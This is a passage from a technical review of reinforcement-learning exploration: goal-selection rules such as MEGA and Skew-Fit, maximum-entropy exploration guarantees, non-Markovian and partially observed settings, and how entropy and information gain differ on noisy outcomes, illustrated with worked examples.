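The largest speed-ups in the paper come from comparisons with other groups' published results. Sibling Rivalry, an earlier method for long-distance tasks, needed about 7.5 million steps to reach 90% success on PointMaze and 25 million on AntMaze. MEGA was almost 100 times faster on PointMaze and roughly 10 times faster on AntMaze. These speed-ups cannot be credited to goal selection alone, because Sibling Rivalry used PPO, an on-policy algorithm that discards old data. Goal GAN, which generates goals of intermediate difficulty, also used an on-policy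 algorithm and covered 71% of a smaller ant maze in 175 million steps. MEGA was roughly 1,000 times faster on that maze, but so was the plain HER agent, so Pitis and colleagues credit most of that gain to off-policy learning and relabelling.

The comparison within the same code is better evidence for the rule, but it favours MEGA because Pitis and colleagues tuned the common settings by running MEGA on PointMaze and then gave those settings to every agent. It also used few runs per method, three according to the caption of the main results and five according to the appendix.

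### How often the agent reached its goals

Proposition 3 assumes that every attempt succeeds. In the Fetch tasks, MEGA reached its chosen goal in only about half of its attempts, because the arm often knocks a block off the table and then has great difficulty repeating the result. The Achieved agent succeeded nearly every time, even on FetchStack2, because it kept choosing familiar goals, but it never learned to stack the blocks.

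The harm from missing a goal depends on where the agent lands. In the earlier example the agent missed C and landed in the heavily visited A, which made the rarest goal a bad choice. Pitis and colleagues simulated a case where misses land close to the goal. The agent aims at one of 101 positions in a row and hits it 40% of the time, lands one place away 40% of the time, and lands two places away 20% of the time. They averaged 50 runs, each starting from the middle position. The minimum-density rule raised the entropy of the buffer almost as fast as an oracle that knew these probabilities and maximised the exact entropy gain, and much faster than Achieved or Diverse.

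The oracle's one remaining advantage was that it steadily reached new positions, whereas the minimum-density agent found none from roughly the 55th to the 100th attempt, which it spent evening out its visits to interior positions. The oracle accounts for the 30% chance that an attempt at the outermost known position ends somewhere unvisited, but the minimum-density rule depends only on how often the agent has visited the position it is aiming at.

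Pitis and colleagues also tried to replace the assumption by learning q(g′ | ĝ), the probability that an attempt at goal ĝ ends at g′. They estimated it as a ratio of two kernel densities, one over pairs of chosen and achieved goals and one over chosen goals alone, then scored each candidate by its expected entropy gain over ten possible outcomes. On PointMaze this produced lower entropy than the minimum-density rule at first, while the model had little data, and higher entropy later. The agent needed slightly fewer steps to learn the task, but the run took three times as long, so they kept the simpler rule. The test covers only the easiest case for such a model, because pairs of goals have 4 dimensions in PointMaze but would have 12 in FetchStack2.

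*DISCOVER* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella et al., 2025) gives independent evidence against aiming for perfect success. Its agent adjusts goal difficulty to hold its success rate at a fixed level, and it learned best at about 50%. At 100%, an agent is mostly practising what it can already do. The theory can predict how the buffer will change only if the agent reliably reaches its goals, but an agent that is still learning needs goals it sometimes misses.

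### More dimensions and open spaces

Diaz-Bone and colleagues used MEGA, including its cutoff, as a baseline for an agent that has to reach a single distant target. Their own method chooses past goals that are reachable, novel and likely to lie on the way to the target, and it judges all three with an ensemble of critics. The critics' average estimate indicates how reachable a goal is, and their disagreement indicates what the agent has not yet mastered. The experiments used ten seeds on an ant maze, a robot-arm task and randomly generated point mazes with two to six dimensions.

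In the point mazes, MEGA and the other undirected rules eventually succeeded in two dimensions but consistently failed above three, even with 50 million steps and when reaching the target in only 10% of attempts counted as success. DISCOVER solved mazes with up to six dimensions. The volume of the space explains most of the difference. With each dimension divided into ten parts, a two-dimensional maze has 100 cells and a six-dimensional maze has a million. A target gives the agent a direction, so it can ignore most of these cells, but unsupervised pre-training provides no target.

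The density estimate also gets worse as dimensions are added. If normalised goals followed a standard normal distribution, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 50 points within one bandwidth of the densest spot in two dimensions, but only about 0.0002 in six. In six dimensions, the estimate would therefore depend mostly on the distance to the nearest recorded goal. MEGA still solved FetchStack2, which has six-dimensional goals. One likely reason is that the blocks usually rest on the table, so the agent has far less space to cover than the number of coordinates suggests.

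Unbounded goal spaces cause a different problem. On the robot-arm task, which has such a space, Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that plain HER outperformed some of the undirected rules, which they think wandered into irrelevant regions. Pitis and colleagues had already seen this on FetchStack2. After about 5 million steps, MEGA's performance began to fall because the table has no walls and the agent started to pursue goals beyond its edge. OMEGA stayed stable because it had switched to the task's own goals by then. Without a boundary, there is always a rarer place further out, and the buffer has no uniform distribution to approach. Pitis and colleagues also warn that such an agent could set itself unsafe goals.

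### Goals the agent cannot reach again

In PointMaze and AntMaze the agent always starts from about the same place, so it can still reach anywhere it has been. Yang and colleagues built grid worlds where this isn't true. One is a larger version of their example of rooms with no door between them. In another, the agent can wander into a room where almost every action leaves it stuck. Using 20 seeds, they compared their full rule, rarity times reachability, with rarity alone. The rarity-only version chose unreachable goals about eight times as often as the full rule, and kept choosing them throughout training. It did well only where every goal was reachable, as in MountainCar, a standard task in which a weak car has to rock its way up a hill.

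The rarity-only agent differs from MEGA because it has no cutoff. Yang and colleagues did not run MEGA itself, reasoning that DISCOVER and another recent method had already outperformed it. But their version of DISCOVER omits the term for the direction of the target, which gave the original its largest gains over MEGA. Their experiments show that reachability matters. They do not show how much better a smooth reachability score is than MEGA's crude cutoff.

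They also found a limit that applies to any rule of this kind. In Pendulum, where the agent has to swing a weight up to reach rare positions, the entropy of visits fell during training even under their full rule. Each attempt takes many swings through common positions, which the formula for entropy gain does not count.

The minimum-density rule holds up well in a discrete world where the agent can count its visits. Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober (2026), in *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, use a method that favours fairly familiar goals over entirely new ones. To compare it with MEGA, they changed its settings to favour the least-visited goals instead. In a grid of nine rooms with doors and keys, this imitation of MEGA performed almost as well as their own method, with slightly noisier results.

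### Goals from images

None of these tests required the agent to find a goal space for itself. Yang and colleagues obtained good results with up to eight hand-picked goal coordinates, but they say that counts stop working for images in any form. Almost every image is unique, so all the counts are nearly equal and choosing the rarest goal is little better than choosing at random.

In *Imagine Beyond!*, Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2025) tested the minimum-density rule on images of four mazes and of a robot arm confined by walls. Their agent uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code, learns to reconstruct the image from it, and can also generate new codes. Each goal is such a code. They used MEGA's kernel bandwidth, sample size and number of candidates, and measured how many evenly spread test goals the agent could reach. Across six seeds, the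 rule did not improve on drawing goals at random from the autoencoder.

Castanet and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. They had trained the autoencoder to give extra weight to images it modelled poorly, so the random codes already included many rare places. When they trained it on ordinary buffer samples instead, the agent stayed stuck in a small part of the maze. In their system, the emphasis on rare states therefore acts through the representation, and the choice of goals adds little. The test is not fair to MEGA, however, because the candidates came from the autoencoder rather than the buffer, so the agent might never have reached them. The selection rule they describe also has no value cutoff. A rule that gently favoured goals with about a 50% chance of success improved the results, while one that accepted only goals with a predicted chance between 30% and 70% made them worse.

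Recent methods that still rely on low density mostly have people define the goal space. The exploration policy in *Strict Subgoal Execution* (2025) seeks sparsely visited regions of a known goal space, estimating density with a grid of counts in two or three dimensions and a learned model in higher ones. Hu and colleagues fit a normalising flow to a hand-picked projection of their robot's state. They chose the flow because it takes less compute to evaluate than a kernel estimate on large amounts of data, and because random network distillation and autoencoders provide only proxies for density. Mohamed and colleagues argue that trying to visit every state is futile in high-dimensional settings, so they drop goal selection and take their reward from a contrastive critic.

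## Can an agent reach the maximum-entropy distribution, and what must be assumed?

Pitis and colleagues show which goal raises the entropy of the buffer most at each step, but they do not prove how close to uniform the buffer becomes under the minimum-density rule or how long that takes. Such proofs exist for related objectives, mostly the entropy of a policy's state occupancy, but each depends on assumptions that a learning agent may not meet.

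Even a perfect agent usually cannot reach the uniform distribution. Suppose a corridor has a middle room M with end rooms L and R on either side, and the agent must change rooms at every step. Every second step takes it back to M, so it spends about half its time there whatever it does. The maximum-entropy distribution is the most even one the environment allows, which here is half the time in M and a quarter in each end room.

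### Why averaging works for occupancies and fails for actions

Entropy is a concave function of a distribution, so a mixture of two distributions has at least the weighted average of their entropies. Maximising a concave function is comparatively easy if every mixture of two allowed points is also allowed, because any local maximum is then a global maximum.

The agent chooses a policy, however, and entropy is not concave in the policy. Hazan and colleagues prove this with a six-state environment. The agent moves left or right from the start to one of two states, then left or right again to one of three rooms. Left-then-right and right-then-left both end in the middle room. The numbers below are one possible choice for such an environment.

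| Policy | Left at the start | Left again, after going left | Left, after going right | Share of runs ending in each room |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Second | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Average of the action probabilities | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8, 1/4, 3/8 |
| Average of the occupancies | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

Each of the original policies spreads the agent evenly over the rooms, with an entropy of 1.099 nats. Averaging their action probabilities lowers the entropy to 1.082 nats. The chance of ending in a room is the product of the action probabilities along the route, so averaging those probabilities does not generally give the average of the two policies' chances of ending there.

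Occupancies behave better. Let d(s, a) be the discounted share of time in which the agent is in state s and takes action a. Some policy produces d exactly when d is never negative and, for every state s,

Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) d₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′)

where d₀ is the distribution of starting states and the last sum covers all pairs (s′, a′). The equation balances the time spent in s against the time that flows into it. It is linear in d, so any mixture of two valid occupancies is valid too. The agent recovers the policy by dividing d(s, a) by the total time in s. This weights each policy's choice by how often that policy visits the state, which is why the last row of the table has 2/3 where the simple average has 3/4.

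If the environment is small and the agent knows its transition probabilities, a standard solver can find the maximum-entropy distribution. If the environment is unknown or the policy is a neural network, the agent needs another way to search the space of occupancies.

### Adding one policy at a time

Hazan and colleagues search that space with the Frank–Wolfe scheme described earlier, which adds policies one by one to a mixture. In each run, the agent follows a single policy drawn at random from the mixture. Each round of the algorithm has four steps:

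1. Estimate the occupancy of the current mixture, to within ε₀ for every state.
2. Use the gradient of the objective at that estimate as the reward. For the smoothed entropy −Σ d(s) log(d(s) + σ), the reward is −log(d(s) + σ) − d(s)/(d(s) + σ), which is highest for rare states.
3. Ask a planner for a policy that earns within ε₁ of the best possible total of this reward.
4. Add the new policy to the mixture with weight η, and multiply all older weights by 1 − η.

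Suppose each policy takes the agent to one of three rooms and keeps it there. The mixture starts with room A alone, and each new policy gets weight η = 0.1. After one round the shares are 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and after two they are 0.81, 0.09 and 0.1. Eventually the planner sends the agent to each room in turn, and the shares rotate through 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. Their entropy is 0.004 nats below the maximum. The mixture never gets closer because η is fixed, so greater accuracy requires a smaller η and more rounds.

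The proof tracks the gap between the mixture and the best achievable value. If β limits how fast the gradient can change, then

new gap ≤ (1 − η) × old gap + η (2βε₀ + ε₁ + ηβ)

The first term follows from concavity, which makes the gradient's estimate an upper bound on the gain from moving towards any other occupancy, including the best one. With the gradient as the reward, the planner's policy scores at most ε₁ below that best occupancy. Each round therefore closes a fraction η of the gap to the optimum, apart from a small error. The algorithm needs about (10β/ε) log(10B/ε) rounds to come within ε of the optimum, where B bounds the objective and its gradient.

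For a fixed β, this number does not depend on the number of states. But for entropy, β is finite only because of the smoothing constant σ, which has to shrink as the number of states S grows, so β grows with S. The guarantee for entropy requires about (400 S/ε²) log(10 log S/ε) rounds. With 100 states and an accuracy of 0.1 nats, that is roughly 25 million planning problems, and the density estimate must be accurate to about one part in eight million.

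In practice the entropy rose much sooner. When Hazan and colleagues tried the scheme on MountainCar, Pendulum and a simulated ant, the agents reached most of the accessible states within a few rounds. These experiments do not test the bound, because the agents were trained to match a uniform target instead of maximising entropy, and they estimated density by counting over a coarse grid.

The assumption about the planner is the hardest to satisfy. The reward is highest in states the mixture has rarely visited, so the planner has to find routes to states for which the agent has little data. An agent that could do this for any reward would already have solved much of the exploration problem. Hazan and colleagues construct such a planner for small environments. It treats a state as unknown until the agent has tried every action there often enough, and plans as if every unknown state gave the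 highest possible reward. The resulting policy either soon reaches an unknown state, which can happen only a limited number of times, or earns close to the best real reward. For large environments, they give no such construction and instead cite the practical success of deep reinforcement learning.

### How much experience the guarantee costs

*Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023) reduces the experience needed by treating the problem as a game. A forecaster predicts which states and actions the agent will visit, and a sampler scores more for visits the forecaster considered unlikely. When both play optimally, the sampler's average score equals the maximum entropy. In the paper's algorithm, EntGame, the forecaster keeps running counts and the sampler plans optimistically against them. Each round needs only one new run of the environment. The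 older method has to estimate a whole occupancy accurately in every round, which is the main reason the experience it needs grows faster as ε shrinks.

The table compares how many runs the proofs require, leaving out constants and logarithms. H is the number of steps per run, A the number of actions and ε the accuracy. The first row gives Hazan and colleagues' bound, which Tiapkin and colleagues converted to their own setting. The last column is a worked case with H = 10, S = 100, A = 4 and ε = 0.1.

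| Algorithm | Runs required, up to constants and logarithms | Worked case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazan and colleagues | H⁴S²A/ε³ + S³/ε⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| EntGame | H⁴S²A/ε² + HSA/ε | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| RegEntGame | H²SA/ε² + H⁸S⁴A/ε | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

Halving ε multiplies the S³/ε⁶ term by 64 and the leading EntGame term by four. (The paper's abstract gives H³ for EntGame, but its table and main text give H⁴.) RegEntGame, the paper's main result, adds entropy regularisation to the game and has the best leading term. In the worked case, however, its second term is so large that its bound is lower than EntGame's only when ε is below about 10⁻⁸. All three are upper bounds, so the algorithms may need far less experience.

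The better leading term still has theoretical value. Tiapkin and colleagues conclude from it that finding a maximum-entropy policy takes strictly less experience than reward-free exploration, in which the agent collects enough data to plan well for any reward specified later.

Their objective also differs from the entropy of an average occupancy, because it sums the entropy of the agent's position at each step, computed across runs. An agent that makes the same tour of all the rooms in every run scores zero, because its position at each step is certain, even though it divides its time evenly among the rooms. The paper's second objective is the entropy of the whole path, which includes the randomness of the environment. This objective directly rewards unpredictable transitions, so a noisy TV would attract the agent.

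### Reweighting the states already reached

Training a new policy in every round is expensive. A goal-reaching agent has a cheaper option, which is to change the goals it sets itself. In Skew-Fit, Pong and colleagues train a generative model q, draw goals from it, and record the distribution p of states the agent reaches. They then give each recorded state s the weight q(s)^α, with α between −1 and 0, and fit the next model to

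p_skewed(s) ∝ p(s) · q(s)^α

If q matches p exactly, the new distribution is proportional to p^(1+α). With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = −1 the distribution becomes uniform in one round. Values in between approach uniformity gradually, because each round multiplies the log ratio of any two shares by 1 + α. With α = −0.5, the buffer of 70, 25 and 5 from the earlier example changes as follows.

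| Round | A | B | C | Ratio of A to C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 14 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 1.4 |

The proof that the goals become uniform requires infinitely many samples per round, learning steps that respond continuously to the data, and a state space of finite volume, without which no uniform distribution exists. The agent must also have some chance of ending up in every state. Occasional random actions provide this if every state can be reached from every other. Two further conditions concern how well the agent learns, and small examples show how they can fail.

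The first is about the density model q, which does not have to equal p. Pong and colleagues prove that if log p and log q are positively correlated, some α close enough to zero makes the skewed distribution more even than p. The result does not cover every α down to −1. Suppose p is (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) and q is (0.60, 0.35, 0.05), which exaggerates how rare the third state is. Skewing with α = −0.25 raises the entropy from 1.081 to 1.096 nats, but α = −1 lowers it to 0.731 because the third state then has three quarters of the probability.

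The second condition is that the states the agent reaches have at least as much entropy as the goals it sets. The agent from the earlier example, which lands in A on 80% of its attempts at C, violates this condition because, with uniform goals, the states it reaches are less evenly spread than the goals. If this agent runs the idealised algorithm with α = −1, its goals move away from uniform and settle at about 49% A, 43% B and 8.5% C. The weights depend on how often the agent aims at a state, so C counts as common even though it makes up less than 2% of the states the agent reaches. The agent therefore rarely aims for C, the goal it most needs to practise, whereas under the minimum-density rule it would keep choosing C.

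Pong and colleagues first simulated a nearly perfect goal-reaching agent in four connected rooms. With α = −1 the goals became almost uniform, while with α = 0 they stayed near the start. The team then trained goal-reaching policies from camera images in simulation with several values of α. Every negative value beat α = 0 at the end of training, although −1 was not always the best. A real robot arm using Skew-Fit learned to open a door almost every time after five and a half hours, while the same method without the reweighting only began to open it after five hours.

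### Replacing rollouts with a fixed-point equation

When a method uses −log d as a reward, the reward changes whenever the policy does, because d is the policy's occupancy. Most such methods repeatedly run the current policy to re-estimate d. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni, 2026) avoids these repeated runs with an algorithm called EVE (eigenvector-based exploration). EVE maximises the entropy of the state–action distribution over an undiscounted infinite horizon, since discounting would give less weight to states that take long to reach.

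They start by adding a penalty for departing from a reference policy π₀. For any fixed reward r, earlier work had solved this problem with a matrix whose entries are

M(s′, a′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) · π₀(a′ | s′) · exp(r(s, a))

when the penalty has weight 1. Let u and v be the left and right eigenvectors that belong to the largest eigenvalue of M. The optimal policy is proportional to π₀(a | s) · u(s, a), and the share of time it spends on each pair is u(s, a) · v(s, a). The occupancy therefore comes from linear algebra, with no need to run the policy.

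Adamczyk and colleagues then set the reward to −log(u · v), so that the agent earns the logarithm of its own rarity. Eliminating v leaves a single equation in u. If x stands for a state–action pair and P₀(x′ | x) for the probability that x′ follows x under the reference policy, the equation is

u(x)² = [Σ P₀(x′ | x) u(x′)] / [Σ P₀(x | y) / u(y)]

The first sum covers the pairs x′ that can follow x, and the second covers the pairs y that can come before it. A pair gets a high value if it leads to pairs with high values and if few pairs with low values lead to it. The algorithm starts with any positive u and applies the equation repeatedly. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that this converges to a unique solution, up to scale, if the agent can get from every pair to every other and the environment does not force it to cycle through groups of pairs in a fixed order. They then make the resulting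 policy the new reference and solve again. Once the two policies agree, the penalty is zero and only the entropy remains in the objective.

The eigenvector equation assumes deterministic dynamics. If V(s′) is the value of being in state s′, the equation scores an action by log Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(V(s′)), while a correct planner would use the average, Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′). The two agree when only one next state is possible. If an action leads to a value of 2 or 0 with equal probability, its average value is 1, but the logarithmic formula gives 1.43, so the agent would prefer the gamble to a certain 1.2. It plans as if it could influence which next state occurs, and u · v then describes visits in an environment with altered transition probabilities. According to Adamczyk and colleagues, the method can be extended to stochastic environments, but this requires an additional loop over "biasing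 functions". The loop restores some of the nesting that EVE was designed to remove, and they do not test the extension.

Their experiment used a deterministic grid in which stepping off a cliff returns the agent to the start. Over five initialisations, EVE reached a higher entropy in fewer updates than the algorithm of Hazan and colleagues and several methods that recompute the reward after each stage. The comparison is in updates, not environment steps, and EVE received the full transition table. An agent without this table would have to learn a model of the environment that also works backwards, because the equation uses the pairs that lead to each pair.

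### When the agent has only one run

These guarantees all concern state visits averaged over many runs or over one endless run. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, distinguish the entropy of the average visit distribution from the average entropy of the visits within each run. Because entropy is concave, the second can never exceed the first.

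The corridor with rooms L, M and R shows how much they can differ. The agent starts in M and records five positions, so it is in M at the first, third and fifth and in an end room at the second and fourth. Three ways of choosing the end room all average 60% of visits in M and 20% in each end room.

| How the agent chooses | Entropy of average visits (nats) | Average entropy within a run (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
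| Pick one side at the start and always take it | 0.950 | 0.673 |
| Flip a coin each time it is in M | 0.950 | 0.812 |
| Take the side it did not take last time | 0.950 | 0.950 |

The first agent never visits both end rooms in one run. A mixture of policies behaves the same way, so the mixture that Hazan and colleagues return can be optimal on their measure and still explore poorly in every run. Converting it into a single policy that depends only on the current state gives the second agent, which still returns to the same side in half its runs.

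The third agent needs memory, because the right action in M depends on where it has been. In this corridor it could use the step number instead, going left on the first move and right on the third. But if moves sometimes fail at random, the agent can no longer tell from the step number which rooms it has visited. Mutti and colleagues prove that the within-run objective always has an optimal deterministic policy with access to the full history. A policy that uses only the current state falls short wherever its best option is to randomise, because randomising doesn't fully make up for the missing memory.

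The optimal policy is hard to compute. Ordinary rewards add up step by step, so a planner can ignore how the agent reached a state. The entropy of a run depends on all its visits together, so the value of visiting L now depends on how often the agent has already been there. A planner can account for this by treating every possible history as a state of a larger environment, but the number of histories grows quickly. With 3 states and 10 steps there are 59,049 sequences of states, and with 100 states and 100 steps there are 10²⁰⁰. The order of visits does not affect the entropy, so the agent could keep only its current position and a tally of visits, but the larger case still has more than 10⁵⁸ tallies. Mutti and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would also solve a large class of problems that have no known efficient method.

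In exact solutions for two three-state environments, the policy with memory achieved a higher average entropy in both. One environment resembles the corridor, and remembering a short stretch of history is enough there. The other is a chain whose last state is hard to reach. The best policy for the chain uses the entire history, because once the agent gets there it needs to know how much time it has already spent in the other states.

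Jain, Lehnert and colleagues, in *Maximum State Entropy Exploration using Predecessor and Successor Representations*, approximate such a policy with neural networks. Their agent keeps a tally of past visits, uses a recurrent network to predict the visits that will follow each possible action, adds the two, and takes the action whose total has the highest entropy. They illustrate the need to look ahead with a four-by-four grid. After two steps right and one down from the top left corner, another step right would reach a new cell, but the agent could then no longer cover the whole grid without revisiting a cell. A rule that only favours unvisited cells could still choose that step. But because the network predicts average future visits, in a random environment the agent scores the rest of its run by the entropy of an average, which is the measure Mutti and colleagues wanted to avoid.

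### When the agent cannot see the state

An agent that receives only an observation X, and not the true state S, can still maximise the entropy of its observations. Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs*, ask when that is good enough. (A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent sees only part of the state.) Their most useful result is the bound

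H(S) ≥ H(X) − H(X | S)

The right-hand side is the mutual information between state and observation, which cannot exceed the entropy of the state. H(X | S) measures how much observations vary while the state stays the same. If it is small, an agent with varied observations must be visiting varied states.

Maximising observation entropy can be a bad substitute for maximising state entropy when the noise depends on where the agent is. Suppose one room always produces the same image, and another has a screen that shows one of eight other images at random. An agent that maximises observation entropy makes all nine images equally common, so it spends 8/9 of its time in front of the screen. H(X) is then 2.20 nats and H(X | S) is 1.85, which gives a lower bound on state entropy of only 0.35. The bound is exact here because each image identifies its room. Equal time in both rooms would give a state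 entropy of 0.69.

Rooms that look alike cause a milder problem. If two of four rooms look identical and there is no noise, an agent that sees each of the three images a third of the time has an observation entropy of 1.10 nats, and its state entropy is at least that high. But its observation entropy is the same whether it visits one of the identical rooms or both, so its state entropy can be anywhere from 1.10 to 1.33 nats. The maximum for four rooms is 1.39.

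When observations in Zamboni and colleagues' grid worlds were only slightly noisy, an agent that maximised observation entropy covered the states nearly as well as one that could see them. It fell well short when observations were much noisier. In a third grid, some observations were almost random and the rest nearly reliable. The agent did better there when it knew how the observations were generated and was penalised for unreliable ones.

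The theoretical case for this penalty is weaker than the case for the bound, because it relies on a second theorem that limits H(S) − H(X) to the logarithm of the largest singular value of the observation matrix. That limit fails when two states share one observation, because the gap can then reach log 2, twice the theorem's limit. The penalty is also meant to measure how uncertain the state remains after an observation. In the room with the screen this uncertainty is zero, since every image identifies its room, so an exact penalty would not draw the agent away.

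### Coverage within runs and across runs

Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2026), in *Maximum-Entropy Exploration with Future State-Action Visitation Measures*, try to make each run more varied without giving the policy memory. In each state, their agent receives a reward equal to the entropy of the places it will visit from then on, with nearer steps weighted more heavily. An agent that enters a dead end therefore receives little reward for the rest of the run, even if other runs explore elsewhere. The distribution of future visits satisfies a recursive equation, so a network can learn it from old data much as a critic learns values.

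They prove that the expected total of these rewards is a lower bound on the entropy of the overall occupancy if the starting distribution is close to the distribution the policy goes on to visit. Otherwise the bound has a correction term that grows with the difference between the two. The argument is similar to the one for single runs. The reward averages the entropies of many separate futures, and the entropy of their mixture is at least as high as that average.

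The experiments compared three agents built on Soft Actor-Critic in Minigrid, a collection of small mazes. The first maximised only action entropy, the second the entropy of its overall occupancy, and the third the entropy of its future visits. In the hard-to-explore mazes, the second agent had the best overall coverage, with the third close behind. The third had the best coverage from a given starting position in every maze, though the second sometimes matched it. The third also learned faster, which Bolland and colleagues attribute to its use of old data.

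Bolland and colleagues measure coverage within a run differently from Mutti and colleagues. For each starting state, they average the visits over all possible runs and then compute the entropy. In the corridor, where every run starts in M, all three agents in the table would score 0.950 on this measure, including the one that never visits both ends in the same run. When every run starts in the same place, the measure is identical to overall coverage, and Bolland and colleagues found that the second and third agents often performed about equally in such mazes. The trade-off they report is therefore between covering the maze from each starting point and covering it across all of them.

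They also added the intrinsic rewards to a task reward for reaching a goal. The more complex exploration rewards sped up learning in some mazes, but none of the three had a significant advantage in the end when each method used its best settings.

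## When do entropy and information gain recommend the same behaviour?

Maximising entropy and maximising information gain recommend nearly the same behaviour when every action has a deterministic outcome. They can recommend very different behaviour when outcomes are random, because an agent can keep collecting varied experience from those outcomes after it has nothing left to learn.

### Information gain as a difference of two entropies

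Suppose the agent considers several candidate models θ of its environment and gives each a probability p(θ). When it takes action a in state s and observes the next state s′, it revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule. The expected information gain is the KL divergence of the new beliefs from the old ones, averaged over the next states the agent expects:

IG(s, a) = E over s′ of D_KL(p(θ | s′) ‖ p(θ))

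This form requires a belief update for every possible outcome. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard rearrangement that avoids the updates. The divergence is an average of log [p(θ | s′) / p(θ)], and by Bayes' rule this ratio equals p(s′ | s, a, θ) / p(s′ | s, a), where the denominator is the average prediction of all the models. Substituting gives

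IG(s, a) = H[p(s′ | s, a)] − E over θ of H[p(s′ | s, a, θ)]

The first term, the predictive entropy, measures how uncertain the agent is about the next state. The second measures how uncertain it would still be, on average, if it knew which model was right. For the lever that either always opens the left door or opens a door at random, the predictive entropy of the first pull is 0.81 bits. The outcome has zero entropy under one model and one bit under the other, so the second term averages 0.5 bits and the information gain is 0.31 bits, as before.

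The predictive entropy is also the agent's average surprise, where the surprise of an observation is −log p(s′). An agent rewarded for surprise therefore maximises the first term and ignores the second.

### When every action has a certain outcome

If all the candidate models are deterministic, each predicts a single next state and the second term is zero, so expected information gain equals expected surprise. Information gain also equals surprise for each observation. Seeing s′ rules out every model that predicted a different state and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. Each remaining model's probability is therefore multiplied by 1/p(s′), and the divergence is −log p(s′).

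The identity depends on the agent's beliefs, so a deterministic environment is not enough to guarantee it. Suppose the lever always opens the left door, but the agent still thinks the outcome might be random. The first pull then gives 0.42 bits of surprise but only 0.08 bits of information.

A similar simplification applies to entropy. Schweighofer and colleagues (2021), in *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measure how exploratory a policy is by the entropy of its transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward r and a next state. The probability of a transition is ρ(s, a) · p(r, s′ | s, a), where ρ is the state–action occupancy. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the entropy splits into two parts:

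H(transitions) = Σ ρ(s, a) H[p(r, s′ | s, a)] + H(ρ)

The first part is the randomness of the environment, weighted by how often the agent visits each state–action pair. With deterministic dynamics it is zero, and only the entropy of the occupancy remains. By this measure, a policy then explores best if it visits all state–action pairs equally often.

The two objectives still differ in how they treat repetition. Suppose an agent faces a panel of four buttons, each wired to one of eight lamps, which it lights on every press. For each button, the agent initially considers all eight lamps equally likely, whatever the other buttons do. The first press of a button gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, and later presses of that button give none. The table shows four ways of dividing 100 presses among the buttons.

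| Presses of each button | Information gained (bits) | Entropy of the presses (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 12 | 2.00 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 12 | 0.24 |
| 50, 50, 0, 0 | 6 | 1.00 |
| 100, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0 |

Both objectives favour trying every button. After that, the information-gain agent has no preference among the buttons, while the entropy agent must keep its presses even for as long as it runs. In this setting, the total information gained is 3 bits times the number of different buttons tried. Schweighofer and colleagues use a similar measure, counting a dataset's distinct state–action pairs instead of estimating its entropy, partly because the count is easier to interpret.

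For entropy and information gain to agree about what to try first, the agent must also be equally uncertain about each action, and those uncertainties must be independent. Suppose the agent knows that all four buttons light the same lamp, but not which lamp. It learns everything from one press, but the entropy of its presses is still highest when it uses all four equally often.

### What a coin teaches and a noisy TV does not

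A coin of unknown bias shows what happens when outcomes are random. If the agent considers every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely, it expects heads half the time, so the first flip has a predictive entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If it knew the bias, the entropy would range from zero for a coin that always lands the same way to 0.693 nats for a fair coin, with an average of exactly 0.5 nats over all biases. The first flip therefore gives 0.693 − 0.5 = 0.193 nats of information. The table shows later flips, averaged over all possible biases.

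| Flip | Expected surprise (nats) | Expected information gain (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| 2nd | 0.637 | 0.137 |
| 3rd | 0.606 | 0.106 |
| 10th | 0.542 | 0.042 |
| 100th | 0.505 | 0.005 |

The first hundred flips give about 52 nats of surprise in total but only 1.9 nats of information. On average, the surprise per flip never falls below 0.5 nats, and for a fair coin it stays near 0.693 nats indefinitely.

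An agent rewarded for surprise or prediction error keeps watching a noisy TV because the random images keep predictive entropy high however long it watches. Information gain subtracts the part of this entropy that watching cannot remove, so the reward fades as the agent learns how often each image appears.

The transition entropy of Schweighofer and colleagues does not subtract the entropy due to random outcomes. If one action has a certain result and another has eight equally likely results, transition entropy is highest when the agent takes the random action eight times out of nine. They accept this and compare it to experimental design, where noisy conditions need more measurements. The comparison holds at first, because the agent can learn the certain action's result in one try but needs many tries to learn the random action's probabilities. Once the agent knows those probabilities, however,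 information gain stops favouring the random action.

The reward can take a long time to fade. Suppose the screen has 1,000 possible images and the agent starts with a uniform prior over their possible frequency distributions. The first look gives 0.42 nats of information. After a hundred looks, the next one still gives 0.39 nats, because the agent has seen fewer than a tenth of the images and has learned little about any of them. The coin gives only 0.005 nats at the same stage. An agent that is certain from the start that all images are equally likely learns nothing from the screen and leaves at once. How long a noisy TV holds an information-gain agent therefore depends on the prior, although the agent eventually leaves under every reasonable prior.

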